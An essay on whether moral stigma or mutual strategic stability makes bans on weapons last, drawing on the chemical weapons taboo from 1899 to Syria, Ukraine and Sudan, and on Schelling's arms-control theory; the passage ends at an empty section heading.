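# Whether moral stigma or strategic stability makes bans on weapons and technologies last longer

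## What stigma, stability and durability mean

Since at least the nineteenth century, governments have agreed to forgo certain weapons and methods of war, including poison gas, blinding lasers, landmines, biological weapons and some classes of nuclear missile. They have defended these agreements mainly on the moral ground that using such weapons is shameful and the strategic ground that each rival is safer if all of them hold back. Some of the agreements have outlived the states that signed them, and others collapsed fairly soon after they were signed. Scholars of international relations disagree about whether the reason for a ban has much effect on how long it lasts.

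Anyone drafting a ban, whether on a munition or on a form of advanced AI, has to take a side in that disagreement, because the terms depend on what the drafter thinks will make the ban last. A drafter who expects stigma to sustain the ban will want a preamble about human suffering, a simple total ban and as many signatures as possible, and may accept weak inspections. One who relies on mutual security will want the few rivals that matter to join, and limits that each can check. A drafter who suspects that governments give up only what they do not need will worry less about the wording than about what the weapon can do.

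From here on, a *prohibition* means any written or tacit rule against making, holding, deploying or using a technology. The term can also include caps on numbers, which matter mostly for nuclear arms.

### Stigma and taboo

*Stigma* is the shared judgement that a technology or practice is shameful, so that users lose standing whatever they gain. After the Congress of Vienna declared for abolition of the slave trade in 1815, for example, the British foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, tried to argue that slave traders were enemies of humanity, whom any state might prosecute as it would pirates. A trader could not answer that charge by pointing to his profits, which is how a stigma is meant to work. The argument was controversial at the time, according to Securing Europe, a history project at Utrecht University.

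A *taboo* is a stigma so strong that people rule the act out without weighing costs and benefits. For example, people rule out eating human flesh without comparing it with other meat. If historians find in the archives that ministers weighed the costs and benefits of an option and then rejected it because the publicity would be bad, the ministers were acting under a stigma at most.

### Stability and reciprocity

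*Strategic stability* is a condition in which rivals gain nothing by striking first (crisis stability) or by building more arms (arms-race stability). Mikhail Gorbachev and George H. W. Bush agreed on a formal definition in June 1990 (Dvorkin, 2019, *Preserving Strategic Stability Amid U.S.-Russian Confrontation*). It centered on removing either side's incentive to launch a nuclear first strike, and one remedy was to put fewer warheads on each missile.

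A hypothetical example shows why that helps in a crisis. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, each missile carries ten warheads, and two warheads reliably destroy one silo. An attacker can fire 20 missiles, destroy all 100 on the other side and still have 80 left. Both governments know this, so both have a reason to strike first. If each side keeps its 100 missiles but puts only one warhead on each, that reason disappears, because an attacker would have to fire all 100 to destroy 50 and would have none left when facing the other 50.

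Missile defence is the usual example of how arms races work. If one side builds interceptors, the other adds missiles or decoys to get past them, and the first side then wants more interceptors. The United States and the Soviet Union limited such defences by treaty in 1972, and the United States withdrew in 2002. Dvorkin reports that Russia later refused to consider further cuts in its own arsenal because of American defences, although he judges that no such system could stop a retaliatory strike of hundreds of warheads. Stability therefore depends partly on rivals' beliefs, which can be wrong.

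*Reciprocity* is restraint that each side maintains because the other would answer a violation in kind. For example, an army feeds its prisoners properly because the enemy holds some of its own soldiers. Reciprocity is a way of enforcing a rule, whereas strategic stability is a state of affairs, and rivals can have either without the other. Two rivals may treat each other's prisoners decently even though their missile forces are in the unstable position described above.

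Researchers on international norms (shared expectations about how states ought to behave) have drawn a similar distinction. In *Things We Lost in the Fire*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) separate moral norms, which are meant to hold for everyone, from conventions, which people follow because they see the benefit, like driving on the right. They add that the types mix in practice, especially in law, which makes it hard to sort treaties into those based on stigma and those based on security.

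### The reason given and the reason obeyed

The *rationale* of a prohibition is the reason its supporters give for it. Those who obey it may have other motives, as the history of whaling shows. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits, adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. Environmental groups had campaigned for it by stressing the intelligence of whales and the cruelty of the hunt. By the end of the decade commercial whaling had stopped. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann credit American pressure as well as shame. US law allowed the president to ban seafood imports from countries that undermined fishery agreements, and Washington threatened sanctions against remaining whalers such as Japan and the Soviet Union. Iceland and Norway even gave up scientific whaling, which the moratorium permitted.

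The moral case against whaling mattered because the campaign shamed the United States, once a whaling country, into supporting the ban. US trade law then pushed other countries to change, though they may have felt no shame about whaling.

The ban on privateering is a more cynical case. The 1856 Declaration of Paris outlawed privateers, which were private ships licensed by a government to seize enemy merchant vessels. Lemnitzer's *Power, Law and the End of Privateering* (2014) describes the declaration as an aggressive and successful British move against the main weapon of the United States at the time.

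Two governments can also do the same thing for different reasons. In *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation*, Stimmer (2025) separates the justification a state invokes from the action it says must follow, and argues that the stability of an outcome depends on whether states agree about the justification, the action or both. For example, two neighbouring states might both leave a weapon in storage, one because its leaders find it vile and the other because its leaders fear retaliation. An outside observer could not tell the two apart until the second state stopped fearing retaliation.

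### Four measures of durability

*Durability* is how long a prohibition lasts. It can be measured in at least four ways: how many years the rule stays in legal force, how far states comply, whether the rule recovers after a violation, and whether it binds the states able to build the weapon and likely to want it. A single treaty can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. For example, a hypothetical treaty signed by 120 states in 1960 might ban the use of acoustic weapons that permanently deafen soldiers. It could still be in legal force today without binding the states able to build those weapons and likely to want them.

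| Measure | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legal life | The treaty is still in force and nobody has withdrawn | Very good |
| Compliance | 119 of the 120 parties have never used the weapon | Very good, on paper |
| Recovery after violations | One party used it in a border war in 1985; nobody protested, and its neighbours wrote the weapon into their own war plans | Bad |
| States that matter | The three countries that manufacture the weapon never signed | Bad |

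This treaty is more than sixty years old and almost universally obeyed, but most of its parties never had access to the weapon, and the one party known to have wanted it went ahead anyway. An advocate and a critic could therefore argue indefinitely about whether moral bans "last", both citing accurate facts.

*How instant and universal international law is born* describes how the Declaration of Paris achieved universality even though the United States refused to join and fought to prevent a customary ban on privateering. However, the rights the declaration gave to neutral shipping later collapsed.

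Existing research offers some help in deciding which measures should count most. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann consider a norm stable as long as compliance stays fairly high and the states subject to it still describe breaches as breaches. A violation that other governments condemn may even strengthen the rule. A violation that passes without comment, as in the invented border war, is the worrying sign. Simmons and Jo (2019), in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation*, look instead at how widely important actors support a norm in their beliefs, rhetoric and conduct. This is close to measuring support among the states that matter, so a long list of signatures from countries without the weapon should count for little.

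### Bans on use and bans on possession

A ban on use is easy to obey in peacetime, because governments can comply while keeping the weapon in storage. The ban is tested when a party is at war, has the weapon and thinks it would help. If the parties to a sixty-year-old ban have fought only two such wars, the ban has been tested twice, and the other years provide very little evidence of its durability.

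A ban on possession comes under strain immediately, and again with every defence budget, every rumour of a hidden stockpile and every outside country that acquires what the parties gave up. The United States and Russia were not at war in February 2019, when Washington announced that it would leave the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and Moscow responded in kind. Dvorkin notes that Russian critics had long complained that China, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan all had missiles of the type Russia had renounced.

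A ban on possession is also easier to break in secret than a ban on use, because a stockpile can stay hidden for years, while an attack leaves casualties and usually witnesses. Bans on possession therefore depend much more on *verification*, the means by which parties check that others comply. The New START treaty on long-range nuclear arms allowed up to eighteen inspections a year and required forty-two different kinds of notification.

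Lifespans are hard to compare when bans cover different things. The early ban on gas weapons covered only their use, whereas the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow limited what each side could hold. If the gas ban lasted longer, part of the reason may be that a ban on use is tested only in war, while a limit on possession is also tested in peacetime. The difference between stigma and strategic stability may have little to do with it.

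### Disputes that weaken a rule and disputes that do not

Some scholars took any dispute over a norm as a sign that it was decaying, while others thought that arguing about a norm kept it alive. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann proposed that the effect depends on what the dispute is about. In an *application dispute*, a state accepts the rule but contests whether it covers a given case, or what it requires there. In a *validity dispute*, a state contests whether the rule should exist at all. A government disputes the application of the ban on poison gas if it claims that tear gas falls outside the ban, and disputes the ban's validity if it claims that gas is no worse than artillery and should be legal.

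Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, tested the idea on six cases. The four contemporary cases are the prohibition of torture, the responsibility to protect populations from mass atrocities, the duty to prosecute international crimes through the International Criminal Court, and the whaling moratorium. The two historical cases are privateering and the transatlantic slave trade. They found that norms tend to weaken when challengers dispute their validity, but tend to survive disputes over their application unless those disputes become permanent. The torture ban endured, while the whaling moratorium and African support for the court weakened.

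*Contestation from within* (Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff, 2024) examines how disputes over applying a norm turn into disputes over the norm itself. In 2008 the International Criminal Court's prosecutor sought an arrest warrant for Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan. The African Union asked the UN Security Council to suspend the case for the sake of peace efforts in Darfur, which the court's statute allows. The Council took note of the request but did not suspend the case, and a proposal to let the General Assembly grant such suspensions also failed. Complaints about particular cases then gave way to charges that the court was a colonial instrument. The African Union called on its members to withdraw, and Burundi did so in 2017. By contrast, other states did not take up the American challenge to the torture ban in the early 2000s, and the UN committee that oversees the ban left room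 for argument, which helped to contain the dispute. In the contemporary cases, a sense that the institutions were unfair turned complaints into rejection.

In the historical cases, the relative power of the challengers mattered instead. *Norm Disputes*, the project page of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF), lists slavery and privateering as norms that "completely eroded". Britain was the leading challenger of both practices. The norms that eroded were apparently old permissions, whereas a weapons ban is a prohibition.

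The finding needs some caution because none of the six cases is a modern weapons ban, although privateering comes near. It is also partly circular. If a norm counts as strong only while states still call breaches breaches, a widespread dispute over its validity is already half the definition of a weak norm, so the independent evidence has to come from compliance. Lesch and colleagues also warn that a dispute presented as one about application can gradually weaken a norm, and that powerful states may attack a rule's validity from the start because they care less about shaming. This is a problem for stigma, since powerful states are often the ones with the weapons.

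Scholars have not settled on one explanation of why norms last. Lesch and Zimmermann (2025) review the debate in *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations*. They find that some scholars measure a norm's strength by its legal form and institutions, others by compliance and implementation, and others by how far states agree on it. They group the explanations under five headings: power and coercion, socialisation and stigmatisation, contestation and crisis, precedent and deviance, and institutionalisation and legalisation. They call for research that combines these factors and identifies the conditions under which a strong norm starts to decline. Their list includes stigma but has no separate heading for mutual security between armed rivals. This is probably because norm research developed in the 1990s around human rights, the rule of law and democracy, and so is better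 suited to testing whether moral stigma makes bans last than whether strategic stability does.

### Three positions

On the stigma view, bans last when states come to see the weapon as shameful, because shame still restrains them when they would gain from breaking the ban.

On the mutual-security view, they last when each rival expects to end up worse off after a violation, because the others would answer it.

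On the usefulness view, states keep the bans that make them give up little and drop the rest, so how long a ban lasts depends on the weapon's *military usefulness*, meaning what it adds that available substitutes cannot.

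## The case for stigma, and a century of rules against gas

People who hold the stigma view usually start with poison gas. Armies used artillery, machine guns and bombs throughout the twentieth century, and few governments proposed to abolish any of them. But a government that uses gas today can expect most other states to condemn it. The political scientist Richard Price gave the best-known explanation for this difference in his book *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997).

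Price is a constructivist, which means he thinks that what a state wants depends partly on shared ideas about what kind of state it is and how such states behave. In *Norms and Deterrence*, he and Nina Tannenwald, who made the parallel argument about nuclear weapons, accept that fear of retaliation has helped to keep gas off the battlefield, but they argue that fear explains too little. In the Second World War both sides also had good reason to fear retaliation for firebombing cities and sinking merchant ships, and they did both anyway, so something must have made retaliation with gas seem different.

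Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, doubts that governments reject gas because it is uniquely horrible. In *All Quiet on the Western Front*, the German novel of the First World War, tanks frighten the soldiers most. In 1926 the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, called gas "one of the most humane weapons of warfare". If people who had lived through gas attacks disagreed this much, the nature of the weapon can hardly explain why nearly all governments now reject it. Price therefore looks for the explanation in history, using genealogy, a method he takes from Friedrich Nietzsche and Michel Foucault. A genealogist traces a moral rule back through accidents and struggles for power, without assuming that it began for a good reason.

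### How the taboo is supposed to work

In Price's account, governments begin by treating the weapon as a category of its own. People usually object to particular uses of a weapon, such as shelling a hospital, and accept its other uses. With gas, they objected even when soldiers used it on other soldiers. "No gas" is also a simpler rule than "no gas against civilians", because nobody has to argue about who the victims were.

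Abstaining then becomes a sign of a country's status. In the late nineteenth century, European governments saw taking part in the laws of war as one of the qualifications of a "civilised" nation. A government that used gas risked losing that status, and its ministers could worry about this even if they didn't care about enemy soldiers.

The ban also changes what armies prepare for. Suppose a general staff in 1930 expects its government to forbid gas. Officers ask for less money for it, train fewer men to use it and build their careers in other branches. Ten years later, a commander who wants to use gas has too few shells and no trained units. His staff will record only the shortage of shells in the minutes, and a historian who reads nothing else will conclude that morality had no part in the decision.

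When someone breaks the rule, other governments restate it by condemning the act. Price draws on the scholars Friedrich Kratochwil and John Ruggie, who argue that whether a norm survives violations depends on how the violator justifies them and how others respond. A government that falsely denies using gas, for example, has at least not claimed a right to use it.

The stigma has also lasted because civilians have rarely experienced gas attacks. They never got used to gas as they did to aerial bombing, so each attack still shocks people as if the weapon were new.

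This account is plausible but hard to test. Price and Tannenwald attribute armies' lack of preparation and the special dread of gas partly to the taboo, and they warn that "norms" versus other causes may be a false choice. By that reasoning, almost any explanation of non-use can count in favour of stigma. Budgets and planning papers are therefore the most useful evidence, since they can show whether officers neglected gas because of the ban or for another reason.

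### A ban on a weapon nobody had

The first modern ban came from the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, where delegates prohibited shells designed to spread asphyxiating gases. Nobody had yet developed such a shell. In BackStory's radio interview *The Thin Red Line*, Price calls the ban "almost a throwaway" because the delegates gave up nothing by agreeing to it.

The American delegation refused to accept the ban. One member of the US commission noticed "a certain disposition" among the others "to attach odium" to the refusal, as Price records in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995). The stigma therefore slightly predated the weapon, whereas most new weapons acquire users and defenders before anyone bans them. Price and Tannenwald think this timing may be the main reason gas became so disreputable.

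The 1899 declaration, however, covered only projectiles. It bound its parties only in wars with one another, and it lapsed as soon as a non-party joined the fighting. In April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. Because they had not used projectiles, Germany could claim to have kept to the letter of the declaration. This was a dispute over how the rule applied, but Germany also disputed the rule's validity, arguing that gas was no crueller than blowing men apart with howitzers.

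In 1919 the director of the French chemical services claimed that France had held back its more toxic gas shells until Germany fired comparable ones, breaking the letter of the declaration too. Price advises caution about such postwar accounts. If this one is true, French commanders still cared about the wording of the ban after gas had killed many of their own men. That restraint did not last, and by some estimates 40 percent of artillery shells carried chemicals by the end of the war.

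The first ban on gas failed almost completely to secure compliance in its first major test. The rule was new, and the people who drafted it had thought it unimportant. It also covered only one method of delivery, so an army could avoid it by changing its equipment.

### The Geneva Protocol and its reservations

After the First World War, supporters of chemical weapons did more than opponents to revive the ban. Chemical companies in the United States and Britain wanted tariffs, and the armies' chemical warfare departments wanted to survive peacetime budget cuts, so both exaggerated how dangerous the next gas war would be. In 1921 the *New York Times* told its readers that three drops of a new poison would kill anyone they touched. The campaign backfired because frightened people asked for a ban instead of a bigger chemical corps.

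At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like high explosive and banning its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. The US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through an absolute ban instead. Price and Tannenwald report that he would have settled for less if he had met stiff opposition. He met little, because the other delegates thought they were repeating the Hague declaration and did not expect the clause to matter much. The Washington treaty never came into force, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits using poisonous gases and bacteriological methods in war.

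The American role counts against the view that governments ban only what they do not need. *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* notes that US officials recognised their country "would undoubtedly give up a material advantage" if gas warfare ended, yet they promoted the ban anyway. The Senate was less supportive, and Senator David Reed complained that the protocol would force American troops to stab and shoot "the next savage race" they fought instead of blinding them for an hour or so. The United States did not join until 1975, so for fifty years the protocol did not bind one of the states that mattered most.

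Most of the states that joined attached reservations, under which the protocol would no longer bind them towards any country that broke it. In effect, they promised only not to use gas first. The protocol also left them free to make and store gas.

These reservations complicate the case for stigma because they made the best-known stigma-based ban also, in law, a system of reciprocity. The signatories at Geneva called gas shameful but kept it ready for retaliation, whereas a state that signs a ban on torture does not reserve the right to torture in retaliation.

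### Ethiopia, and then a world war without gas

Italy was the first to test the protocol when it used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36. It argued that Ethiopians had shown themselves unworthy of "the rank of a civilized nation". The idea of civilisation was supposed to restrain governments, but Italy used it as an excuse, because a rule for civilised nations could be taken to protect only those nations. Other governments often behaved as if they agreed, and ignored reports that Japan was using gas in China. In 1936, however, the mere suggestion that someone might use gas in Spain led Britain to send diplomats to warn of the consequences. The Spanish insurgents said that they had gas but would not break international law by using it.

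Many people expected the Second World War to be a gas war. Although the Nazi government murdered people with gas in its camps, the armies in Europe did not use it against each other. According to Price and Tannenwald, historians generally give three reasons: each side threatened to retaliate, governments and the public abhorred gas, and the armed forces were not ready to use it.

Some direct evidence suggests that the ban contributed to the lack of readiness. President Roosevelt strongly opposed gas, and in the BackStory interview Price explains that American officers struggled to get money for a weapon they were not supposed to use. They then worried that the enemy was better equipped, and German officers worried that the Allies were. Price also cites a postwar study in which two German authors attribute the low priority of gas in German budgets at least partly to legal restraints. He mentions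 a competing explanation by Jeffrey Legro, who attributes the unpreparedness mainly to the organisational culture of the armed forces.

Fear probably mattered more than stigma in the decision not to use gas. Price himself writes that fear of retaliation largely restrained Hitler, whose other conduct gives little reason to think he cared about appearing civilised. The Allies were not especially principled either. The historian Ulf Schmidt found that they came very close to launching a full-scale chemical attack in both Europe and the Far East.

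The Pacific war is better evidence for stigma. Alden Waitt, a general in the American chemical service, called gas "the most promising of all weapons" against Japanese soldiers dug into caves. Price and Tannenwald maintain that American troops did not use gas even though Japan could not have retaliated. This slightly overstates Japan's weakness, since Japan had gas and was using it in China, but it could not have retaliated on anything like the American scale. Even so, much of the restraint depended on Roosevelt, who died in April 1945, and Harry Truman does not seem to have shared his antipathy to gas. Price wonders whether the United States would have used gas if the island campaign had lasted another year or two.

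The absence of gas from the war later became an argument against using it, whatever the reason for that absence. At a US Senate hearing in 1990 on Iraq's use of gas, someone remarked that even Hitler had not used it. Nobody in the room knew why Germany had refrained, but one participant said, "We do know it did not happen." A government that holds back for fear of retaliation can therefore strengthen a stigma without meaning to, because when a weapon goes unused for long enough, people start to think that decent countries do not use it.

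### Iraq and the Chemical Weapons Convention

During its war with Iran in the 1980s, Iraq used mustard gas and the nerve agents sarin and tabun. In 1988 it gassed thousands of Kurdish civilians in the town of Halabja. Iraq did not admit using chemical weapons until the last year of the war, when its leaders said they supported the general rule against them but had a right to defend their territory. Tariq Aziz, the foreign minister, told his critics that they lived on a peaceful and "civilized continent".

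Price and Tannenwald point out that Iraq never argued, as Germany had in 1915, that gas was as humane as other weapons. They take this as a sign that the taboo had grown stronger, because hardly anyone could defend gas in public any more. But this was a change in what governments were willing to say. Iraq still used gas for years, and the Reagan administration and most other governments played the attacks down. Because governments were so reluctant to condemn the breaches, the ban on gas was in poor shape for much of the 1980s by Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's standard.

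The taboo then recovered, which is among the best evidence for the stigma view. A short history of the taboo in The Conversation credits outrage over Halabja with spurring governments to finish the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997. The Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It forbids their use even in retaliation, which closes the 1925 loophole. A new body in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), inspects the facilities of its members, which now number 193 states. In July 2023 the United States finished destroying its stockpile, the last that any party had declared.

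Some Arab governments had opposed the Convention because Israel kept an undeclared nuclear arsenal. They asked why they should give up their deterrent while others kept theirs. Price and Tannenwald observe that these governments were arguing about who may possess weapons of mass destruction, not defending the use of gas. The distinction is fair, although a country that keeps gas as a deterrent has to be willing to use it in some circumstances.

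The treaty's drafters included declarations, inspections and supervised destruction, which they would hardly have needed if they had expected shame to be enough to enforce it. By then the countries with the largest stockpiles could also do without gas. Price concedes that a country like the United States has other ways to accomplish its missions, though he thinks this does not explain how the world got to that point.

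### Syria

In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people, according to American intelligence. The United States blamed the government of Bashar al-Assad, which blamed the rebels. President Obama threatened air strikes but decided to ask Congress for approval first. Russia took up the idea that Syria could avoid an attack by giving up its chemical weapons, and within a month Syria had agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and open its facilities to inspectors.

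That October Price argued on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that the attack was reinforcing the taboo. Both sides in the civil war denied using gas, which implied that a legitimate government could not use it. The outcry was much louder than it had been over Iraq. He wrote that about 100,000 deaths from ordinary weapons had not led any country to contemplate intervention, but the use of gas had. He also saw no "stampede" of governments waiting to copy Assad.

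Chemical attacks in Syria over the following years weakened this argument. Reports of chlorine bombs began in 2014. In 2016 a joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations found the Syrian government responsible for at least three chemical attacks and the Islamic State responsible for one with mustard gas. In April 2020 an OPCW team blamed the Syrian air force for attacks on Ltamenah in 2017, two of them with sarin. The team based its conclusion on the type of munition, the aircraft that dropped it and chemical markers that matched the government's formula for sarin. As al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) points out, inspectors had overseen the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile three years before the 2017 attacks, so the government had either hidden some sarin or made more.

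These findings are official. The team establishes facts, but it cannot convict individuals or make a final ruling that a state has broken the Convention, according to its fifth report (OPCW, 2026).

States did impose some penalties. Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026) recounts that the United States launched air strikes after a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and again after a chlorine attack on Douma in 2018. In 2021 OPCW members took away Syria's voting rights, which they had never done to any state before. But Russia repeatedly used its veto to block the UN Security Council from punishing Syria.

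The extent of the cheating became clearer only after Assad fell in December 2024. Syria had already amended its declaration 20 times, and inspectors still had 26 unresolved questions about it, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights. The new authorities let inspectors into undeclared sites, and in 2026 the inspectors found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets there, Space War reported that May. By September they had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026).

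Price changed his tone as the attacks continued. In an April 2017 article for Good Authority, he called the latest sarin attack "yet another blow" to the norm and said the failure to punish earlier attacks was a serious lapse that had probably encouraged Assad. He still found it striking that every accused party, even the Islamic State, denied using gas, and that nobody argued against having the rule.

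In *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo*, an article for E-International Relations, Brett Edwards and Mattia Cacciatori accept that the use of gas in Syria attracted great attention but deny that this alone shows a stronger norm. Western governments never carried out the air strikes they discussed after the Ghouta attack, the Security Council could not agree on how to assign blame for it, and most of the perpetrators seemed unlikely to face trial. The attacks also showed other governments and terrorist groups that gas was still useful for spreading terror.

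Edwards and Cacciatori also argue that the taboo has a built-in weakness. Price had written that the ban increasingly serves as its own justification. They reply that if nobody has to explain why gas is wrong, people get worse at explaining it and avoid awkward cases that might blur the rule. Their main example is incapacitating agents, chemicals meant to knock people out. Governments are interested in them for police work and counter-terrorism, and the line between those activities and war is often unclear. When Russian forces pumped such an agent into a Moscow theatre in 2002 to end a siege, it killed at least 125 hostages. A government could accept the ban completely and still weaken it by claiming that one chemical after another falls outside it. Lesch and colleagues also warned about this kind of erosion.

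Bentley (2016) argues in *Syria and the chemical weapons taboo* that governments used the taboo strategically, to advance policies that served their own interests, and that applying it to Syria made the crisis worse. The first claim is compatible with Price's theory, because appealing to a taboo is useful only if other people take it seriously. The second is a criticism of the ban's effects, which might be harmful even if the taboo is very durable.

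Price's evidence from denials is weaker than he makes it sound. Assad's government had an obvious reason to deny the 2013 Ghouta attack, since an admission would have invited American bombing. Its denials show that admitting to gas was risky, but not that shame held anyone back, and the government went on to use chlorine and sarin while issuing more denials. Better evidence is that other governments did not rush to copy Assad, even though they could see that he stayed in power for eleven years after Ghouta.

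### Ukraine and Sudan

Ukraine alleges that Russian forces have used munitions filled with riot-control agents or toxic chemicals more than 14,000 times since 2022. The official findings are much narrower. The OPCW has confirmed that laboratories found CS, a type of tear gas, in samples from a trench where, according to Ukraine, a Russian drone dropped a grenade in September 2024. The Convention forbids tear gas as a method of warfare, although police may use it. The OPCW has not said who used the gas. Ukraine's own investigation is the first to link it to the Russian military, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). The United States went further in 2024, accusing Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War.

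Russia denies all of this and accuses Ukraine of using illegal munitions itself. Its envoy to the OPCW claims that Ukraine's 79-page report rests on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). In November 2026, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop (Dunya News, 2026, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*). The same article mentions Western intelligence findings that Russian troops used the gas to drive Ukrainians out of their trenches and then shot at them in the open. If that is right, even a mild agent can be useful in trench warfare, and a government may be tempted to treat it as too minor to count.

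The United States alleges that the Sudanese army has used chemical weapons in the country's civil war, but there has been no official finding so far. In *Former investigators have 'every reason to believe' chemical weapons were used*, Harding (2026) reports former investigators as saying there is a very strong circumstantial case about a 2024 attack at the al-Jaili oil refinery. Harding's newspaper, The National, is based in the United Arab Emirates, which Sudan's government accuses of arming its opponents, and this is a reason for caution about the claim. Sudan said in July 2026 that it was ready to cooperate with the OPCW.

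The OPCW's Executive Council is examining the allegations, and Sudan will lose its seat there in May 2027, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026). This may be ordinary rotation rather than punishment, since Rwanda loses its seat at the same time.

### Whom armies have gassed

Supporters of the mutual-security view reply to Price that, since the First World War, armies have used gas only on people who could not retaliate with it. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue more generally in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that fear of enemy reprisal, not international condemnation, restrains armies in the heat of war.

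The main cases can be sorted by whether the target could have answered in kind.

| Conflict | Could the target answer with gas? | Did the attacker use lethal gas? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany on the Western Front, 1915 | Not immediately | Yes, and the Allies soon followed |
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Yes |
| Japan in China, from 1937 | No | Yes |
| Germany and the Western Allies, 1939–45 | Yes | No |
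| United States against Japan, 1941–45 | Only on a small scale | No |
| United States in Korea and Vietnam | No | No |
| Iraq against Iran and the Kurds, 1980s | Not on a comparable scale | Yes |
| Iraq against the US-led coalition, 1991 | Yes, or with something worse | No |
| Syria against rebel areas, from 2013 | No | Yes |

Iraq is the most damaging case for Price. An American military intelligence officer expected the 1991 war to be chemical "probably from the very first hour". Iraq's government had gassed Iranians and Kurds a few years earlier, and its moral views had presumably not changed much by 1991, but it did not use gas on an enemy that could have destroyed it.

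Some cases in the same table are a problem for the mutual-security view. If fear of reprisal were the only restraint, we would expect the United States to have used gas in the Pacific, Korea and Vietnam. Price and Tannenwald add the French war in Indochina and the Soviet war in Afghanistan, where allegations that Soviet forces used gas remain unsubstantiated. They argue that without the taboo, armies would have used gas whenever it was convenient, with little protest. An enemy's inability to retaliate seems nearly necessary for gas use, but it is clearly not sufficient.

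These one-sided wars come closest to testing stigma alone, and the results are mixed. The governments that held back had reputations to protect, but also plenty of other firepower. In Vietnam the United States dropped napalm, sprayed defoliants and used riot-control agents while insisting that none of this was chemical warfare. A sceptic could say that it gave up very little. The governments that did use gas either thought of their victims as outside the civilised world, as Italy did, or, like Assad's by 2013, were fighting for survival and had already lost most of their standing, which made them hard to shame.

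Even then, stigma can work through third parties, because it gives other governments a reason to punish an offender when the victims cannot. Syria surrendered its declared stockpile in 2013 because it feared American bombs, and by Price's account nobody had been contemplating an intervention before the gas attacks. But this works only if someone is willing and able to punish the offender. Iraq had no such enemy until 1990, and Russia's veto protected Assad in the Security Council for years. If Russia is the violator in Ukraine, it can also veto any Security Council penalty against itself, which leaves the 34 governments that condemned it to act on their own.

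## The case for mutual security, and the arms treaties built on it

Since 1918, armies have used gas almost only against people who could not retaliate with it. People who hold the mutual-security view expect the same pattern with other weapons, whether or not anyone finds those weapons shameful.

### Agreements between enemies

Much of the theory comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), an essay he wrote in 1960, he argued that Washington and Moscow could cooperate without trusting each other. Both wanted to avoid a war started by a false alarm, and both would save money if neither built weapons that merely cancelled out the other's. Schelling thought pretending to trust each other might even get in the way. Ancient rulers who hated one another exchanged hostages and drank wine from the same glass, which deterred treachery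 without requiring sincerity.

The only penalty for breaking such an arrangement is that the other side may do the same. Schelling's example was the pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958 without a treaty or inspections. He thought each side would probably start testing again if the other did. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. This was the response he had described, but the pause had lasted less than three years.

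Rivals who cannot negotiate need limits that both can recognise. Suppose two armies face each other across a river. They can both follow a rule that nobody crosses it, even if they have never discussed the rule. A rule that patrols of up to forty men may go two miles past the river would need a conference, maps and someone to count the patrols. A simple boundary like the river is a *clear line*, or in Schelling's term a focal point. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints passages from Schelling's book *Arms and Influence* that give "no gas" and a rule against all nuclear weapons as examples.

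Schelling also saw a problem with his own approach. Judging whether a weapon makes war more or less likely takes technical analysis, and experts disagree. A satellite that gives warning of an attack may turn out a year later to be good at finding targets to attack. Negotiators who want to ban only the dangerous weapons therefore have to draw fine distinctions, and the reasons for those distinctions go out of date quickly. If he was right, governments that limit arms for the sake of stability will often write complicated rules that they soon have reason to reopen.

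### Fear of reprisal in wartime

Scharre and Lamberth support their claim about reprisals with cases from both world wars. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet after reports that British and French troops tortured and killed soldiers they caught with one. The case is partly about stigma, since the troops presumably took revenge because they thought the bayonet cruel. In the Second World War, Germany bombed Warsaw and Rotterdam, whose defenders could not bomb Berlin, but Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities because he expected Britain to respond. That restraint collapsed after German bombers hit central London by mistake and Britain bombed Berlin.

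Schelling makes a similar argument about prisoners of war. Some of the governments that fought the Second World War were run by war criminals, yet to a surprising extent they followed the Geneva rules on prisoners. He doubts that morality had much to do with it. The eastern front is harder for his argument to explain, because about three million Soviet prisoners died in German captivity even though the Soviet Union held German prisoners and could take revenge on them. The threat of reprisal does little to deter a government that plans to destroy its enemy and expects no later dealings with it.

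Scharre and Lamberth also find that an agreement's legal status has little effect on whether states keep it. They mention that the United States and the Soviet Union refrained from pursuing neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons even though no treaty required it. This overstates their restraint on anti-satellite weapons, which both countries tested during the Cold War. China and India have since tested them too.

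### A worked example

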